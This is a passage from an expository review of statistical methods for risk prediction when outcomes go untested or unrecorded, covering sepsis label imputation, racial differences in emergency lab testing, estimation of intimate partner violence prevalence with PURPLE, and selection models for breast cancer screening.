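The headline 28.9% is the largest reduction in calibration error relative to traditional methods, from 0.235 to 0.167 in the last column. The largest reduction relative to the best earlier method, which applies the odds-ratio limits without the further restrictions, is 9.8%, from 0.132 to 0.119. Where hidden influence was strongest, the earlier method did slightly better, but no method was much use there. On a measure of overall fit, the robust score barely improved on giving everyone a risk of 50%, and weighting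 and doubly robust estimation did worse. With no hidden influence, the robust method was less accurate than plain weighting, so an analyst who uses it may lose accuracy without knowing whether the protection was needed.

The analyst also has to choose Γ, which cannot be estimated from the data. Edmonds and colleagues knew roughly what value to use because they had created the hidden influence themselves. An agency would have to ask its caseworkers how much their private knowledge affects their decisions, perhaps using the influence of a recorded factor as a guide. The method is at least not very sensitive to a bad guess. With a hidden factor of 7, setting Γ at 55 raised its calibration error from 0.119 to 0.131, while the error of the version with odds-ratio limits alone rose from 0.132 to 0.185.

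Historical rationality is the restriction most likely to make the score less accurate for some groups than for others. When Edmonds and colleagues reversed their simulated decision-makers, so that help went to people who needed it less, the robust score's calibration error was 0.149, against 0.119 for doubly robust estimation. The restriction and the single value of Γ both apply to the population as a whole. Caseworkers who judged need well in one community and badly in another could therefore satisfy the restriction on average, while the score was wrong for the people they misjudged.

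## Sepsis tests in hospital: imputing results for untested patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals would like to predict it before it becomes obvious. To train a model, researchers need to know which past patients had it. Reading every chart costs too much, so they apply a rule to the hospital's database. Under Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016, a patient must have failing organs and a suspected infection. An infection usually counts as suspected if staff gave antibiotics and took a blood culture within a set time of each other. A blood culture is a sample that a laboratory incubates to see whether microbes grow. A patient without a culture cannot meet the rule, however ill they are, and goes into the training data as free of sepsis.

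An untested-as-negative model is trained on data that label every untested patient as negative. Researchers accept this labelling because the obvious alternative, training only on tested patients, may produce a model that works only for the minority who get tested. Imputation avoids both problems by keeping every patient in the training data and estimating the missing results.

### Disparate censorship

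*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) defines *disparate censorship* as a difference between groups in how often doctors test them, when researchers record untested patients as negative. The paper distinguishes this from *undertesting*, where doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. If one group is healthier and doctors apply a single standard to everyone, that group gets fewer tests without being undertested. A sicker group can be undertested even if doctors test it as often as a healthier one, because it needs more tests.

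If the test is accurate, the only possible error in these labels is an ill person recorded as healthy. The share of a group's ill people who are mislabeled is 1 − P(T=1 | Y=1, A). In the running example of two equally healthy groups, this share is 44% in group A and 72% in group B.

A model can still rank patients equally well in two groups whose labels are unequal. A model that sees only the symptom does so in groups A and B, because the groups have the same mix of symptoms and the same risk at each symptom level. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens prove that AUC can differ between groups in two other situations. In the first, the groups differ in their features and doctors undertest the sicker one. In the second, the same features imply different risks in the two groups, and doctors' testing does not follow the pattern of risk within each group. The ranking is protected when doctors miss fewer cases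 as risk rises, because the recorded rate of illness, although too low, still rises with the true rate. In their simulations, undertesting the healthier group produced an AUC gap of at most 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of its cases. Undertesting the sicker group produced a gap that widened as doctors missed more cases.

The proofs assume that the features perfectly separate ill patients from healthy ones and that doctors test nearly everyone above a threshold of risk. The researchers say it is unclear how far these assumptions hold in practice. The results also apply only to ranking patients by risk, not to whether the predicted risks are high enough.

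### Black and White emergency patients

Whether doctors test racial groups differently is a separate question. Comparing testing rates alone cannot answer it, because the groups may differ in age or illness. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared the use of seven common laboratory tests in Black and White adults who visited the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals. The data covered 336,824 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 541,310 to Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor.

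Before any adjustment, White patients were more likely to get six of the seven tests. In Boston, for example, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. But the White patients also had a median age nine years higher, and triage nurses had rated them as more urgent on average. The researchers then paired each Black patient's visit, where possible, with a White patient's visit that matched exactly on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. The table gives the White testing rate minus the Black testing rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

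| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Troponin | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

For the other three tests (arterial blood gas, d-dimer and brain natriuretic peptide), no difference was statistically significant at both hospitals.

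Matching removed most of the difference in blood count testing and reversed the difference in testing for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The remaining differences are small in absolute terms, but larger in relative terms for blood cultures, which are uncommon. In Boston, 10.3% of matched White patients and 9.5% of matched Black patients had a blood culture, a relative difference of about 8%. If tested patients in both groups met the rest of the sepsis definition equally often, recorded sepsis would also be about 8% less common among Black patients, purely because of testing. For an outcome defined by troponin, the difference in testing would instead make White patients look healthier than they are.

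The study does not show whether White patients had unnecessary blood counts or Black patients missed necessary ones. The four matching variables also leave out other illnesses and medical history, which could account for some of the remaining difference in testing. Triage scores can be biased, but the results were similar when the researchers repeated the analysis without them. Hospital admission explains part of the pattern, which is reassuring only if admission decisions were fair. Even after matching, 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients in Boston were admitted, and some testing differences narrowed among patients with the same admission status.

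### Filling in the missing results

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose an imputation method for this kind of data. It belongs to a family called *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between estimating a hidden quantity and refitting a model as if the estimates were data. Here the hidden quantity is whether each untested patient was ill. As before, m̂(X) is the predicted risk. The estimated testing probability, ê(X, A), now depends on the patient's group as well as their features. The method has five steps:

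1. Train the risk model m̂ on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model, ê, on everyone, to predict who gets a test. Leave it fixed from then on.
3. Give every patient a label q. For a tested patient, q is the true result, 1 or 0. For an untested patient, q is the current prediction m̂(X), such as 0.40. A fractional label of this kind is a *soft pseudo-label*.
4. Refit m̂ on everyone, using these labels and an added penalty.
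5. Go back to step 3, and stop when the fit to a held-out sample no longer improves.

Valdrighi and colleagues fill in rejected applicants' missing labels with nearly the same rule as in step 3, but they draw each yes or no at random using the predicted probability.

The refit in step 4 needs a measure of how badly a prediction b fits a label a. Chang and Wiens use the standard one, cross-entropy, which is ℓ(a, b) = −a log b − (1 − a) log(1 − b). Let R be the recorded result, which is 1 after a positive test and 0 after a negative test or no test. The refit minimises the sum over all patients of

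ℓ(q, m̂) + q × ℓ(R, m̂ × ê)

The first term pulls the prediction towards the label. In the second term, m̂ê is the estimated chance that a patient is both ill and tested, and so has a positive result on file. For an untested patient, R is 0 and the second term becomes −q log(1 − m̂ê), which penalises high predictions more heavily where testing is likely.

Take an untested patient with a pseudo-label of 0.40 and a testing probability of 0.5. The refit looks for the m̂ that minimises

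−0.40 log m̂ − 0.60 log(1 − m̂) − 0.40 log(1 − 0.5m̂)

The first two parts alone are lowest at m̂ = 0.40. For all three together, setting the slope to zero gives

ê(1 + q)m̂² − (1 + 2qê)m̂ + q = 0, or 0.7m̂² − 1.4m̂ + 0.4 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is 0.345. With a testing probability of 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.390, and with 0.9 it gives 0.297. If doctors never test such patients, the penalty disappears and the estimate stays at 0.40.

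Chang and Wiens want this pattern because a model trained on recorded results overestimates risk for the kinds of patients whom doctors test often, compared with equally ill patients whom they test rarely. Lowering the estimates where testing is common counteracts this. The penalty is harder to justify as a claim about an individual patient's risk. It treats the lack of a positive result as mild evidence of health, because an ill patient of that kind would probably have had one. But if testing depends only on recorded features, an untested patient's missing result adds no information about their health beyond those features. Chang and Wiens point out that the penalty vanishes for untested patients if one replaces ê with the actual decision T. The penalty is therefore best understood as a deliberate adjustment, and experiments are needed to show whether it helps.

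### Why repeated refitting does not end at zero

Each refit lowers the pseudo-label, and the next refit starts from the lower value. For an untested patient considered on their own, with a testing probability of 0.5, the estimate would fall from 0.40 to 0.35, 0.30 and then 0.27, reach about 0.15 after ten rounds, and keep falling towards zero.

Tested patients prevent this because their labels are true results, which stay the same in every round, and one model makes the predictions for everyone. The model cannot give untested patients a risk near zero while giving tested patients with the same features a risk that fits their results. The penalty does not lower the predicted risk for tested patients either. The second term of the loss is smallest at a predicted risk of 1 for a tested patient who was ill, and the term is zero for one who was healthy. Early stopping, with a limit of 50 rounds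 in the simulations, gives some further protection. The starting point seems to matter little. When Chang and Wiens started from random predictions instead of a model trained only on tested patients, the median AUC was 0.787 rather than 0.791, and the gap between groups was the same.

This anchor inflates the risk estimates, because a positive result contributes to both terms of the loss and a negative result to only one. Suppose a model is flexible enough to give every kind of patient its own estimate, and is refitted on a very large sample until the estimates stop changing. For patients with a true risk of 30%, it will estimate about 44% if doctors test 80% of them, and about 41% if doctors test 40%. The scores can be useful for ranking patients, but a hospital should not read them as probabilities.

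These two figures also show the opposite pattern from the calculation for a single refit, where more testing meant a lower estimate. Over many rounds, the penalty lowers estimates further for patients whom doctors rarely test, because they have fewer true results to counteract it. Chang and Wiens prove that the penalty grows with the testing probability for one patient in one refit, but they describe large-sample guarantees for the whole procedure as unclear. Their neural networks also share information between similar patients and stop training early, so the practical effect has to be measured by experiment.

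### Results on simulated patients

Chang and Wiens compare groups by the gap between their *ROC curves*. An ROC curve plots the share of ill people whom a model flags against the share of healthy people whom it flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The AUC is the area under this curve. The gap is the area between two groups' curves. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 if the model detects the same share of cases in both groups whenever their false alarm rates are equal.

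A single threshold can affect two groups differently even when the gap is small. In the running example, the untested-as-negative model that uses both symptom and group gives people with the symptom a risk of 24% in group A and 12% in group B. The two ROC curves are identical, so the gap is zero. But a clinic that flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would find 60 of the 100 cases in group A and none in group B.

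The simulation used 20,000 patients each for training, tuning and evaluation. Each patient had two features and belonged to one of two equally large groups. In the main scenario, a quarter of all patients were ill and a quarter were tested. Illness was twice as common in one group (33% against 17%), but doctors tested that group half as often (17% against 33%). The researchers repeated the scenario with 12 different relationships between features and illness, and reported the median and extreme results.

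The imputation method had a median group gap of 0.030 and a median AUC of 0.787. The AUC was higher for the tested-only model (0.815) and lower for the untested-as-negative model (0.657). SELF, a method that discards labels it classifies as unreliable, had the next-smallest group gap (0.034), but its AUC was 0.677.

Further runs of the same scenario, with slightly different medians, show what each part of the method contributes and how the whole method compares with causal inference methods. The ranges in brackets cover the 12 relationships.

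| Method | AUC | Gap between ROC curves |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in once, no penalty | 0.676 (0.644–0.715) | 0.063 (0.036–0.086) |
| Fill in repeatedly, no penalty | 0.767 (0.733–0.813) | 0.056 (0.016–0.086) |
| Full method | 0.791 (0.763–0.820) | 0.031 (0.019–0.072) |
| Tested-only | 0.808 (0.623–0.876) | 0.052 (0.020–0.093) |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.829 (0.598–0.874) | 0.048 (0.020–0.104) |
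| Doubly robust | 0.643 (0.558–0.769) | 0.117 (0.080–0.216) |

Imputing the missing results only once works badly because doctors in this simulation follow a sharp rule about whom to test, so many untested patients look unlike anyone who was tested and their first imputed results are poor. Repeating the imputation corrects much of this error. Adding the penalty then improves both columns, so within this method greater equality does not reduce accuracy.

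A hospital that switched from the tested-only model to the full method would lose 0.02 to 0.03 of AUC at the median and reduce the gap by about 0.02. Its results would also be more predictable. In the least favourable of the 12 relationships, the tested-only model's AUC fell to 0.623, while the full method's never fell below 0.763. Since a hospital does not know which relationship holds among its own patients, this predictability may be a better reason to choose imputation than the smaller gap.

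Chang and Wiens argue that their method does not trade accuracy for equality. They pooled models from every scenario and compared those with similar AUCs. Among models with AUCs between 0.825 and 0.875, the average gap was 0.028 for imputation and 0.050 for tested-only models. Above 0.875, the gaps were about the same. This comparison doesn't show which method a hospital should choose for a single set of patients, because two models with the same AUC may come from scenarios with different testing and illness rates.

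The main scenario also suits the method. Across 224 simulated settings, the method did best when doctors undertested the sicker group and tested at least half as many people as were ill. It lost its advantage on the group gap when the sicker group got more tests. When doctors tested very few people, it did worse than its rivals on both measures, and when they tested many, the tested-only model was good enough. The method also needs roughly correct testing probabilities. Flattening them strongly towards 50% raised the median gap from 0.031 to 0.071.

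### Results on intensive-care records

For a more realistic test, Chang and Wiens used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They selected 5,301 Black and White patients and used 13 measurements from the first three hours, such as white blood cell count, blood pressure and breathing rate. The task was to distinguish patients who developed sepsis in the following eight hours from patients who never did. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true. They then hid some outcomes using an artificial testing rule based on breathing rate and blood pressure, and varied the weight it gave each. In the main version, one racial group was 1.5 times as likely to be tested as the other.

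| Method | Median AUC | Median gap between ROC curves |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the true labels | 0.633 | above 0.105 |
| Full imputation method | 0.620 | 0.105 |
| DragonNet | 0.593 | 0.088 |
| Trained on one racial group only | 0.342 | 0.082 |
| Group peer loss | not stated | 0.070 |

The imputation method performed almost as well as the model that had every true label, and this time it had a better AUC than the tested-only model. But even the model with every true label had an AUC of only 0.633.

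Three other methods had smaller gaps between groups than imputation, but a small gap alone doesn't make a method good. The model trained on one racial group ranked patients worse than chance, so its gap was small because it performed similarly badly in both groups. Group peer loss, which assumes that labels are wrong at a constant rate within each group, had an AUC that varied by 0.182 depending on the testing rule, compared with 0.065 for imputation. DragonNet is the strongest alternative to imputation. It estimates how much group membership affects testing and uses the result to correct a model that treats untested patients as negative. Its AUC was 0.027 lower than imputation's and its gap was 0.017 smaller. Its AUC hardly changed between testing rules, although it had varied by 0.199 on the simulated patients.

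Differences of this size between gaps may be noise, because the test set held only about 1,060 patients, a fifth of the total. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, studied the same measure in education research, where it is called ABROCA. They found in simulations that chance inflates it even when the two groups' true curves are identical, because it counts differences in either direction as positive. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes a significance test that randomly reshuffles the data, and finds that it reliably detects bias only with large samples or large differences, especially when the groups are unequal in size. A gap of 0.105 among 1,060 patients could therefore overstate the real inequality, and ranking the methods by gaps of 0.070 to 0.105 gives weak evidence about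 which is fairest.

The model with the true labels had a larger gap in accuracy between the two groups than the imputation method. Part of that may be chance too, but it means that correcting the labels would not by itself make a model equally accurate for both groups. The 13 measurements may predict sepsis better in one group than in the other.

### What the pseudo-labels assume

The risk model does not use the patient's group as an input, although the testing model does. Chang and Wiens assume that, once the features are known, group membership affects who gets a test but not who is ill, and they use this difference to separate the chance of being tested from the risk of illness. If the assumption fails, patients with the same features receive the same pseudo-label even though their risks differ by group. Suppose the symptom in the running example means a 30% risk in group A but 20% in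 group B. Doctors test 160 people with the symptom in group A and 80 in group B, and find 48 + 16 = 64 cases among the 240. The first pseudo-label is then 27% for everyone with the symptom, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens had given heart attacks as an example of this problem, since men and women can have different symptoms.

Like a model trained only on tested patients, the method assumes that testing decisions did not depend on unrecorded information about illness. The pseudo-labels add no evidence about who is ill, but they let the model learn from the features of untested patients, which can help where there are few tested patients.

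If doctors order cultures because a patient is shivering or looks grey, and nobody records this, the first pseudo-labels will be wrong and later rounds will use them as data. Results from Schubert and colleagues suggest that this problem can be serious. In the simulation where a model ranked untested heart patients worse than chance, weighting on the model's own inputs did not correct the reversal. It disappeared only when the weights used the true testing probabilities, which included the information missing from the model. Chang and Wiens's testing model uses only recorded features and group, so it cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for testing.

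Schubert and colleagues found that predicting a different outcome was a partial remedy. Models trained to recognise types of heart attack that usually show up on an electrocardiogram still had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients, compared with 0.31 for a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal tracing. The same approach for sepsis would mean predicting only the forms that the recorded measurements can detect, if doctors could define them.

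The intensive-care experiment could not test the assumption about unrecorded information, because the artificial testing rule used only group and two measurements that the model also had. The outcomes used as the truth were also slightly flawed, because the roughly 10% of patients without a culture were counted as free of sepsis by definition. The setting was also very different from the one where imputation is most needed. In the matched emergency visits in Boston, about 90% of patients had no blood culture, and White patients were 1.08 times as likely as Black patients to have one, compared with 1.5 times in the experiment. A smaller disparity leaves less for the method to correct. Whether the method would help at all depends on which group is sicker at a given hospital, and we cannot determine this from the records while most patients in both groups remain untested.

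## Intimate partner violence: comparing groups when only some positive cases are recorded

Emergency departments treat many victims of intimate partner violence (abuse by a current or former partner) but often do not learn what caused their injuries. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, cite an estimate that doctors correctly diagnose only about 25% of cases and that this share varies by racial group. *Detecting Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence* explains that many women deny the violence to medical staff out of fear or shame, or do not recognise what happened as violence.

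A recorded diagnosis of partner violence is therefore fairly good evidence that it occurred, but a missing diagnosis means very little. The sepsis researchers had negative blood cultures to anchor their imputed results. The partner violence data include no negative results, and nobody knows which patients a doctor asked about violence. Machine-learning researchers call such data *positive and unlabelled*. Bekker and Davis (2018) note in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* that the same kind of data arises when doctors test both ill and healthy people but store only the positive results.

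Losing the negative results makes estimation much harder. In the running hospital example, doctors tested 160 of the 200 people with the symptom in group A and found 48 cases, a rate of 30%. Without the negative results, an analyst sees only 48 cases among 200 people. That count is consistent with a risk of 30% if 80% of people were tested, 24% if everyone was tested, or 80% if 30% were tested.

### Which positive cases get recorded

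As before, R = 1 means that a positive result is on file, which here is a diagnosis. Let c(X) be the *recording rate*, the chance that a true case with features X gets a diagnosis on file: c(X) = P(R=1 | Y=1, X). If every recorded case is real, then

P(R=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | X) × c(X)

The data give the left side of the equation, and the analyst wants the first term on the right. *Selected completely at random* is the assumption that c(X) is a constant, c, for every true case. Under this assumption, a model that treats untested people as negative ranks people correctly, and dividing its predictions by c gives the true risks. *Selected at random* is the weaker assumption that the recording rate depends only on recorded features. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give a reason to prefer it: whether an ill person sees a doctor depends on their socioeconomic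 status and the severity of their symptoms. The analyst can divide by c(X) if it is known, perhaps from a hospital's testing protocol. Otherwise, a low recorded rate could mean either low risk or poor recording.

Even when c is constant, researchers still have to estimate it. They can use outside knowledge or check a random sample of people. Many methods instead assume that some combination of features always means the condition is present, so the recorded rate among people with those features equals c. That assumption may work for web pages, where a "buy" button shows that a page is commercial, but hardly any injury proves partner violence.

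### Estimating a ratio instead of a rate

Shanmugam and colleagues avoid needing c by estimating only how much more common violence is in one group than in another. Their method, PURPLE (Positive Unlabeled Relative PrevaLence Estimator), makes three assumptions:

1. *No false positives.* Every recorded case is a true case.
2. *Random recording within groups.* Doctors record every true case in group A with the same probability, c(A), whatever the patient's features. The rate can differ between groups.
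3. *Same features, same risk.* P(Y=1 | X, A) = P(Y=1 | X) in every group.

Together they give

P(R=1 | X, A) = P(Y=1 | X) × c(A)

PURPLE fits this product to the recorded diagnoses, using a logistic regression for the risk and one constant per group for the recording rate. Doubling every risk and halving every recording rate leaves the product unchanged, so the data determine the risks only up to an unknown multiplier k. But k cancels in the ratio of two groups' prevalences, because a group's prevalence is the average risk of its members.

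Take two new groups of 1,000 women, J and K. An analyst sees the first row of this table and the last two.

| | J, facial injury | J, no facial injury | K, facial injury | K, no facial injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 800 | 400 | 600 |
| True risk | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| True cases | 60 | 40 | 120 | 30 |
| Recording rate | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 30 | 20 | 24 | 6 |
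| Recorded cases per woman | 15% | 2.5% | 6% | 1% |

Violence is 1.5 times as common in group K as in group J (150 cases against 100), but the recorded diagnoses make it look 0.6 times as common (30 against 50). PURPLE uses the last row. In both groups, the recorded rate is six times as high among women with a facial injury as among the others, so we can assign them a risk of 6 units and the others a risk of 1 unit. The average risk is then (200 × 6 + 800 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 2 units in group J and (400 × 6 + 600 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 3 units in group K, which gives the correct ratio of 1.5.

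The ratio does not determine how many true cases each group has. Recording rates of 100% and 40% would fit the table just as well, with 50 true cases in group J and 75 in group K. So would rates of 15% and 6%, with 333 and 500 cases. A county could use the ratio to divide a fixed budget between the groups, but not to decide how many shelter places it needs. A fitted logistic curve does imply particular risks, but only because of its assumed shape. A reliable outside figure for one group's prevalence would determine the number of cases in both groups, and the breast cancer researchers in the next section use outside knowledge of this kind.

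### Simulated conditions and real labels

Shanmugam and colleagues first tested PURPLE on simulated patients with five features. They compared it with a model that treats untested patients as negative and with three methods that require some combinations of features to occur only in true cases. Only PURPLE recovered the true ratio of prevalence between groups both when the features perfectly separated cases from non-cases and when they did not.

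They then took real hospital visits by Black and white patients and simulated who had a condition, with a probability that depended on how many of a chosen set of diagnosis codes each patient had. One set consisted of codes for head, neck and facial injuries associated with partner violence. PURPLE stayed accurate, while some of the other methods estimated ratios more than four times the true value, and each of the others could be too high or too low depending on the recording rates. In these simulations, patients with the same codes had the same risk in both groups, and cases were recorded at random within each group. PURPLE assumes both conditions, so the results show only that it works when its assumptions hold.

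An experiment in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) is more demanding because it used real labels. Human annotators had rated a large set of online comments as toxic or not, and Shanmugam and Pierson treated those ratings as the truth and hid some of them. In the remaining labels, toxicity appeared more than twice as common among comments about Black people as among comments about white people. PURPLE recovered the true ratio, which was smaller. The data were not constructed to make comments with the same features equally likely to be toxic across groups, although the features came from a model trained to detect toxicity and so were unusually informative.

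### The emergency department estimates

Shanmugam and colleagues applied PURPLE to 293,297 visits by adult women to a Boston hospital and about 15.4 million from a 2019 national sample of US emergency departments. The features were the diagnosis codes from each visit, with nearly 20,000 distinct codes in the national data. A visit counted as a recorded case if it had at least one code from a list that included "battering by an intimate partner".

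The table gives each group's estimated prevalence divided by the prevalence among the other women in the comparison. Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes, and Medicare is mainly for people aged 65 and over.

| Group | National sample | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid | 2.44 ± 0.07 | 2.65 ± 0.31 |
| On Medicare | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| Not legally married | no data | 1.48 ± 0.21 |
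| White | 0.82 ± 0.02 | imprecise |
| Poorest quarter of zip codes | 1.16 ± 0.02 | no data |
| Richest quarter of zip codes | 0.87 ± 0.03 | no data |
| Central counties of large metropolitan areas | 1.18 ± 0.02 | no data |

The ± figures are standard deviations across five random splits of the same data, so they probably understate the uncertainty. The two Boston insurance figures are the same comparison, because insurance status was known only for women on Medicaid or Medicare. Each figure is the reciprocal of the other (1 ÷ 2.65 ≈ 0.38). Much of that contrast must reflect age. The ratios also describe only women who go to an emergency department, so they exclude victims who never seek care.

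Ratios of recorded diagnoses mostly showed differences in the same direction as PURPLE's estimates. The main exception was income, where recorded diagnoses showed no consistent trend but PURPLE's estimates fell as income rose, in line with earlier research on partner violence. Shanmugam and colleagues infer that doctors are less likely to diagnose violence in poorer women. The agreement with earlier research is the only outside evidence for the correction, since no one knows the true ratios among these patients.

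### Do the same injuries mean the same risk?

PURPLE attributes any difference in recorded rates between women with the same codes to recording rather than risk. It can estimate a higher rate for one group only if that group's members have more of the codes associated with violence. Assuming that the same codes imply the same risk is a strong assumption for partner violence. A broken wrist usually has a different explanation in an 80-year-old than in a 25-year-old, and Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that risk given symptoms depends on age. They excluded men partly because the assumption might not hold for them.

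They propose two checks. The first compares PURPLE with a less restricted model in which the link between codes and diagnosis can differ by group. If the less restricted model predicts recorded diagnoses better, at least one assumption is wrong. The second compares PURPLE's predicted rates of diagnosis with the recorded rates in each group. PURPLE passed both checks on the emergency data, but neither check was very sensitive. In the 2021 analysis of the Boston data, recorded cases were so rare that the calibration estimates had wide error bars. Shanmugam and Pierson also left out groups with fewer than 500 test records, such as Asian patients.

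Some violations pass both checks, however large the sample. The values in each row below exactly reproduce the recorded cases in groups J and K, so PURPLE estimates 1.5 every time. In each pair of figures, the first is for women with a facial injury and the second is for women without one.

| | Risk in J | Risk in K | Recording rate in J | Recording rate in K | True cases, J and K | True ratio, K ÷ J |
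|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 30%, 5% | 30%, 5% | 50% | 20% | 100 and 150 | 1.5 |
| K has twice the risk | 30%, 5% | 60%, 10% | 50% | 10% | 100 and 300 | 3 |
| K has half the risk | 30%, 5% | 15%, 2.5% | 50% | 40% | 100 and 75 | 0.75 |
| Doctors miss more cases without an injury | 30%, 10% | 30%, 10% | 50%, 25% | 20%, 10% | 140 and 180 | 1.29 |

Shanmugam and colleagues prove that PURPLE's estimate is a lower bound on the true ratio when the more affected group's risk is higher by a constant factor at every set of features. In the second row, for example, the estimate is 1.5 and the true ratio is 3. They conclude that if PURPLE finds a group to be disproportionately affected, we can be confident that it is. The third row is a counterexample. Group J is truly more affected, with twice group K's risk at every set of features, so the conditions of the proof hold. PURPLE's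 estimate for J relative to K is 0.67, which is below the true 1.33 but wrongly implies that K is more affected. The proof rules out overstating the relative burden of the truly more affected group, but it does not establish which group that is.

The other assumptions are also doubtful here. Doctors probably suspect violence more readily from a bruised face than from a complicated pregnancy, as in the last row. The 2021 version's list of codes included "suspected" abuse and abuse by parents, so some recorded cases may not be partner violence. In simulations, PURPLE's accuracy fell somewhat as the share of false cases rose to 20%. The features can also be incomplete. Akpinar and colleagues (2024) describe administrative data that record services such as mental health care only for people who use public providers, so two women with identical records may have quite different histories.

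### Measuring who goes unrecorded

Much of the recent technical work drops the assumption that positives are selected completely at random, although *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still calls it standard. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) treats methods for biased recording as one of the field's three main families. *PUe* (2026) applies inverse-probability weighting to the recorded cases. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) adds confidence scores to the training data, which raised AUC from 0.682 to 0.711 on a diabetes dataset with 5% of positives labelled. Hospital records of partner violence do not contain such scores.

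More importantly, researchers have now measured recording directly. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) used data from 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort that took blood from everyone at enrolment regardless of medical need. Of the participants with results in the diabetes range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record, compared with 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to record a borderline result.

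Recording was far from random. When Jeong and colleagues sorted people with diabetes-range results by their predicted chance of having a record, the share who had one rose from 20% in the lowest tenth to 98% in the highest. Some of this rise may be circular, because the predictors included appointments and prescriptions, which increase after a diagnosis. Still, with this much variation, it is hard to believe that recording was random within groups.

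The study supports PURPLE's other departure from standard practice, letting recording rates differ between groups. Anaemia was on record for 57% of affected non-white participants and 36% of affected white participants. If the two groups had equal rates of anaemia, the records would make it look about 1.6 times as common among non-white people. Records were also more complete for the most deprived participants (45%) than for the least deprived (34%). Shanmugam and colleagues inferred the reverse for poorer women and partner violence, so an analyst cannot assume that disadvantaged groups are always less completely recorded.

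Jeong and colleagues also tested a correction for biased recording, using recording rates estimated from the blood results. The corrected model found more unrecorded cases of kidney disease and anaemia than an uncorrected one. But training directly on the blood results worked at least as well, even when only a random 10% of the training participants had them. If researchers can measure the condition in a random sample, they may not need the correction. For partner violence, the nearest equivalent would be to ask a random sample of patients in private, but some victims would still deny it.

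## Breast cancer screening: adding outside knowledge about the untested

PURPLE could not estimate the total number of partner violence cases, but for some diseases researchers know the total fairly well from other sources. Cancer registries, for example, record breast cancer diagnoses across a whole country. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses this kind of knowledge to estimate risk among untested women.

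The study included 54,746 women in UK Biobank who were 45 or younger at the start of a ten-year study period. T = 1 means a woman had a mammogram (a breast X-ray) during those ten years, and Y = 1 means she had breast cancer. Britain's National Health Service invites women for routine mammograms only from the age of 50. A younger woman usually has one for a particular reason, such as a lump, and the research database may not include that reason. This makes it hard to assume that testing depended only on recorded information.

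### Modelling risk and testing together

The model gives each woman a risk score with a recorded part and an unrecorded part:

r = b·X + U

Here b is a list of weights, one for each recorded feature, and U stands for everything unrecorded that affects both testing and disease, reduced to a single number. The chance of cancer and the chance of a test both depend on r:

P(Y=1) = s(r)

P(T=1) = s(α × r + d·X)

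The function s(r) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−r) turns any number into a probability. Alpha (α) sets how closely testing follows risk. The weights in d cover everything else that affects testing, such as an age limit for screening or poor access to care. If every weight in d is zero, doctors allocate tests purely by risk. A negative weight for some group means its members get fewer tests than other women at the same risk.

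For example, in a group of women whose recorded features contribute −5 to the score, half might have nothing else of note (U = 0) and a risk of 0.7%. The other half have a worrying symptom that is not in the database (U = 2) and a risk of 4.7%. If α is 1 and d·X is 4, doctors test 27% of the women without the symptom and 73% of the women with it. Cancer is then twice as common among the tested women (3.6%) as among the untested ones (1.8%), although the database shows no difference between them.

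The analyst does not know b, d, α or how much U varies. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts with a range of possible values for each unknown, gives more weight to values that fit the data, and reports the resulting spread of values, called the *posterior distribution*.

### Heckman's selection model

Heckman's model of self-selected samples has a similar structure. It suits outcomes such as wages, which are visible only for people who have jobs. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, set out his two equations, which amount to

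Y = b·X + V

T = 1 if g·X + ε > 0

V is the unrecorded part of the outcome and ε is the unrecorded part of the decision. Heckman assumed that the two together follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with some covariance c. The average outcome among the people we can see is then

b·X + c × φ(g·X) ÷ Φ(g·X)

where φ is the height of the bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to its left, which here equals the testing probability. The second term is the selection bias. The ratio φ ÷ Φ is 1.40 for people with a 20% chance of being observed, 0.80 at 50% and 0.35 at 80%, so the bias shrinks as observation becomes more common.

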